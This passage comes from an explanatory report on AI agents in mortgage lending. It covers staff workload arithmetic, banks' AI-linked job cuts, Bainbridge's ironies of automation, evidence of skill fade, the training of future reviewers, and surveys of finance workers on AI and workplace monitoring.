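| All | 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 |

If the agent took over the ordinary files and staff kept processing the difficult ones by hand, the average time staff spent per file would rise from five hours to eight, even though nobody was working more slowly. The agent would remove 75% of the files but only 60% of the work. If a manager cut the staff by 75%, the remaining staff would have 4,000 hours of work and only 2,500 hours to do it.

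The example lender's agent also prepares the difficult files, which is why a review takes only 45 minutes on average. But the average rises whenever the agent improves. If a correction removes the 100 quickest reviews, at 15 minutes each, reviewers have 20% fewer cases but only 7% less work. The remaining reviews average more than 52 minutes, so a manager who counts closed cases would think the reviewers had slowed down.

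The lender's assumed figures imply a very large fall in staff. Reviews take 375 hours a month, payment releases 90, the sample of unreviewed files 112 and the planted files 30. The total is 607 hours, or seven people instead of 104. This estimate is far too favourable to the agent because it leaves out the time staff spend writing rules, repairing the agent, talking to borrowers and brokers, and handling files too difficult to settle in a 45-minute review. Banks themselves forecast much smaller cuts. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) notes that, according to the Mills Review, most early uses of AI in retail finance had limited autonomy and left people as operators or collaborators.

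### What banks have said and done

ING's best-known figure is a forecast by its chief operating officer, Marnix van Stiphout, that certain operations work would need 25% fewer people once the bank introduced AI, according to Computer Weekly's *ING Bank transforming operations through agentic AI*. He said the bank could use that 25% for growth and more complex tasks. The article also gives AI's effect as a 25% productivity gain, but that would let a team do its old work with only 20% fewer people. A 25% reduction would require a 33% gain. FF News reports that ING has also forecast that it will need 960 fewer staff overall.

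Westpac's Andrew McMullan said that its lending agents had saved more than 150,000 hours, which teams could "reinvest" in serving customers, iTnews reported. His reported remarks don't include the period or the method of counting, so outsiders can't check the figure. At the 120 hours a month assumed earlier, the saving would equal the productive time of about 100 employees if it took one year, or about 50 if it took two, though hours saved are not the same as jobs cut.

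In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would replace 45 customer service roles with an AI voice bot. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. After a dispute before Australia's workplace tribunal, the bank kept the roles. It told Information Age (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*) that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It apologised to the employees, but its statement did not confirm the union's account of the calls.

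This episode is weak evidence that the jobs are safe. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* reports that by May 2026 the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten customer conversations without an employee. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that a South African contractor had cut hundreds of jobs supporting the bank's online chat. Those workers were not on the bank's payroll, so a count of the bank's own employees would miss them. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that by September the union had counted more than 1,000 cuts at the bank that year, while the bank said it had moved more than 500 people to other roles.

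Other banks have announced larger programmes, most of which are still plans.

| Bank | Planned cuts | Cuts reported as made |
|---|---|---|
| Commerzbank | 3,000 by the end of 2030 | None yet from this round |
| Barclays | About 5,000 by the end of 2026 | 1,000 in the first half of 2026 |
| National Australia Bank (NAB) | Up to 2,500 by mid-2027 | None yet from this round |
| ABN Amro | 5,200 by 2028 | 1,000 in 2025 |

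AI is only one cause of these cuts, and the banks often give others. Computer Weekly mentioned Commerzbank's 3,000 cuts alongside the bank's plan to invest €600 million in AI over four years. But Eurofound's *Commerzbank, Internal restructuring in World* (2026) attributes the cuts to a drive for profitability while UniCredit, the largest shareholder, was signalling a takeover. It does not mention AI. Commerzbank was also cutting jobs long before it had AI agents. Retail Banker International reports that the bank removed 10,000 roles earlier in the decade and announced another 3,900 cuts in 2025.

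Barclays' chief executive, C.S. Venkatakrishnan, called AI "the icing on the cake" and said that modernised systems and simpler processes had produced most of the bank's efficiency gains, according to LBC's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs this year as AI makes work more efficient* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Barclays CEO Calls AI 'The Icing on the Cake'* (2026) reports that about 60% of the job cuts are in support functions, including software development. ABN Amro expects to make most of its cuts by not replacing people who leave. Computer Weekly's *Tech central to swingeing job cuts at ABN Amro* describes AI there as part of a programme that also removes old systems and legal entities.

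NAB's announcement did not mention AI. Earlier that month, the bank's technology chief, Pete Steel, had told a parliamentary inquiry that NAB had not lost full-time employees to AI so far and had moved people into customer-facing roles. He did expect workforces to change in size eventually. The union said the bank was moving about 180 of the roles to Vietnam and India, according to Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'*.

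Banks have reasons both to exaggerate AI's part in job cuts and to play it down. Investors may like a bank that seems advanced, while unions and politicians may object to one that replaces people with software. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, suggested that companies may use AI to hide that they hired too many people, according to The Straits Times' *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold*. Wider tallies have the same problem. Employers cited AI in 120,136 of the American job cuts they announced from January to September 2026, about 21% of the total, according to ITWeb's *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (2026). That count is based on the reasons employers gave and includes cuts that may be years away.

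Morgan Stanley forecast that AI and branch closures would remove about 10% of jobs at 35 European banks by 2030. PYMNTS's *AI Could Help Eliminate 200K EU Banking Jobs By 2030* also quotes a UBS analyst who said at the end of 2025 that banks weren't yet improving their efficiency. None of these figures shows how many mortgage staff an agent can replace.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why removing routine work can make the remaining staff less capable. She was writing about industrial plants, where operators had begun to watch automatic controls instead of running the process themselves.

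A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates whatever is easy to specify. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may have little to do with one another. They must also notice when the automatic system fails and take over. They need the most skill at that point, but skill fades without use, and people learn to diagnose a process largely by running it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation would lack their skills. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

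*AI and the ironies of automation* applies this idea to people who check the output of language models. The idea only partly fits a lender. A plant operator may have minutes to act, while a mortgage reviewer can usually spend an hour on a file and ask a colleague. Reviewers also practise on difficult cases every day. But they lose contact with ordinary files, which teach people what a normal bank statement looks like, and they lose practice in assembling a file from start to finish.

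The argument is stronger for former processors who would have to take over if the agent stopped, because they would be out of practice after a few years. It is strongest for new employees, who have no earlier processing skills to rely on.

### Evidence that skills fade

A study of colonoscopy gives some of the most direct recent evidence. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during the examination. They compared examinations that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, so poor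 initial training does not explain the drop.

The study doesn't prove that the AI caused the drop. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed. It also covered only a few months, so the effect could have faded or grown later.

If the example lender's reviewers lost the same proportion of their ability, their catch rate would fall from an assumed 70% to about 55%. They would release 15 more faulty files a month, costing $60,000 at $4,000 per error. But finding a growth on a moving image is a quick visual task, and the closest equivalent in a mortgage file is probably noticing an odd deposit among hundreds of transactions. The skill of comparing a payslip with its year-to-date total should be less likely to fade, because a reviewer can follow a written procedure and check the answer again.

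Research on pilots suggests that thinking skills need attention too. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand had held up fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the usual display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. These mental tasks are more like an underwriter's work than handling the controls is, although an underwriter has more time.

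A lender can test whether its own staff are losing skill instead of relying on evidence from doctors and pilots. It can hide the agent's output on some of the planted files each month and compare the staff's catch rate on those files from year to year. With only a few such files, it would detect only a large decline.

### Where future reviewers come from

Banks are already hiring fewer of the people who would learn on routine work. Debasish Patnaik of McKinsey said banks were cutting their junior analyst classes by as much as two-thirds, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. He called banking "an apprenticeship business" and did not expect banks to stop hiring graduates altogether. Junior analysts prepare presentations and valuation models, so the figure is weak evidence about mortgage processors, but the training problem is much the same.

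When lenders needed people to process files, training staff on that work added only the cost of supervision and the trainees' slower pace. Now that an agent can process the files, the trainee's whole salary during that work is a training cost. If a trainee has to process 300 files by hand before reviewing the agent's work, at five hours each, the lender pays for 1,500 hours of training. A lender may hesitate to pay for this if a competitor can hire the trainee afterwards. If every lender instead recruits experienced reviewers from the others, there could eventually be too few.

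The simplest remedy is rotation, in which current reviewers and trainees would regularly process some complete files by hand, without seeing the agent's work. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, and the US aviation regulator has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Neither recommendation is evidence that the practice works. The colonoscopy results are a reason for caution, because the doctors had continued to perform some examinations without the AI and still found fewer growths.

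If the example lender's four reviewers each took two files a month in rotation, the work would take 40 hours a month. Assuming a 45-minute review costs $60, those hours would cost $3,200. A one-point fall in the reviewers' catch rate would let through about one more error, at a cost of $4,000, so rotation would pay for itself if it prevented that fall. The lender could draw the files from its random sample of the agent's finished work and check the agent at the same time. But the extra hours would raise the reviewers' workload from 78% to 86% of their productive time, and borrowers would wait longer unless the lender hired another person.

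Simulated cases can teach staff to handle problems that come up too rarely to learn through rotation. A lender could assemble 50 archived files with irregular incomes, forged payslips or missing debts, which a trainee might otherwise take years to meet. The trainee would decide each one and learn the right answer immediately. The blood-cell experiment supports this kind of feedback, but it also suggests that practising on too many faulty files would lead to more false alarms. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, and she favoured teaching general methods of diagnosis over set responses to known faults.

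An apprenticeship, in which a trainee works beside an experienced reviewer on real cases, can teach skills that are hard to write down, such as how to question a borrower about a suspicious deposit without accusing them. But the trainee may only watch. Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) describes this problem in surgical training at American hospitals. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needed the trainee's help. A surgical robot let the surgeon do most of the operation alone, so many trainees got little time at the controls and qualified without being good at robotic surgery. A lender could avoid this by having the trainee write a decision on each case before the reviewer discusses it, although that would take some of the reviewer's time.

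Little direct evidence from lending supports any of the three. A cautious lender would start trainees on manual files, use simulated cases for rare problems, and require a minimum score on planted files before trainees decide cases alone.

### More judgement or heavier work

Managers mostly describe the change as an improvement. Tom Degen, head of mortgages at ING in the Netherlands, said the agent would let people concentrate on complex applications and personal contact with brokers. Van Stiphout made a similar argument about ING's checks for financial crime, where software closes the standard alerts so staff have more time for the risky ones. Some employees would surely prefer this work to routine tasks such as renaming attachments.

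Few employees seem to have noticed such an improvement yet. When the Swedish finance union Finansförbundet surveyed its members in early summer 2026, only 11% said AI had made their tasks more skilled, and nearly half said it had not made their work easier, according to Realtid's *AI skulle göra jobbet enklare*. Most reported about the same workload as before, and just over 10% reported a heavier one. Realtid's *AI avlastar inte finansanställdas arbete* adds that 77% said they had not received enough training in how their organisation uses AI, and only 5% had taken part in decisions to introduce it.

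The gains may go mainly to senior staff. *金融業導入AI 全金聯調查*, by 陳, describes a Taiwanese union survey of 1,453 finance employees. High earners and managers reported more autonomy and better chances of promotion, while junior staff saved time but got no pay increase. The respondents were not a random sample, so the pattern is more useful than the exact numbers.

In the Finance Sector Union's *AI use doubles but protections remain woefully inadequate* (2025), 70% of the Australian finance workers surveyed said AI threatened their job security, up from 60% a year earlier, and only 30% felt prepared to work alongside it. A later union report based on interviews, summarised in the union's *AI in finance*, attributes higher workloads and burnout to rushed introductions and minimal training. Nicole McPherson, a union official, argued in remarks carried by the Communist Party of Australia's *Finance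 workers* (2026) that AI intensifies work when it produces more than a person can safely check. Her description fits a review queue with too few reviewers.

These unions are campaigning for job protection, and people with complaints may be more likely to answer their surveys. The questions also cover all kinds of AI, including chat assistants, so they don't isolate the effect of handling exceptions. Dislike of the technology doesn't seem to be the main problem. Business Today's *AI disruption, work pressure pushing BFSI employees towards exit, says report* reports that in an Indian study, nearly one in three finance employees was considering leaving because of stress and rapid change, yet employees were broadly positive about AI.

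Good oversight conflicts with good jobs when testing reviewers with planted files and logged review times means monitoring them more closely. Half of the Australian respondents already described the monitoring at work as high or very high, and more than half said it harmed their wellbeing. Realtid's *Finansanställda vill veta hur de övervakas på jobbet* reports that one in four finance employees in Sweden said monitoring increased their stress, and 54% did not know whether their employer could see or record their screen, mouse or keyboard activity.

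Rikard Nyström, a vice-chair of the Swedish union, told Realtid that finance staff generally tolerate monitoring if it has a clear purpose and they know what the employer records. A lender can meet those conditions and keep its checks by telling reviewers exactly what it logs, agreeing the rules with their union, and using the results of planted files mainly for training. It should also leave review times out of bonus calculations, because a reviewer who loses pay for a slow case has a reason to skip documents such as payslips.
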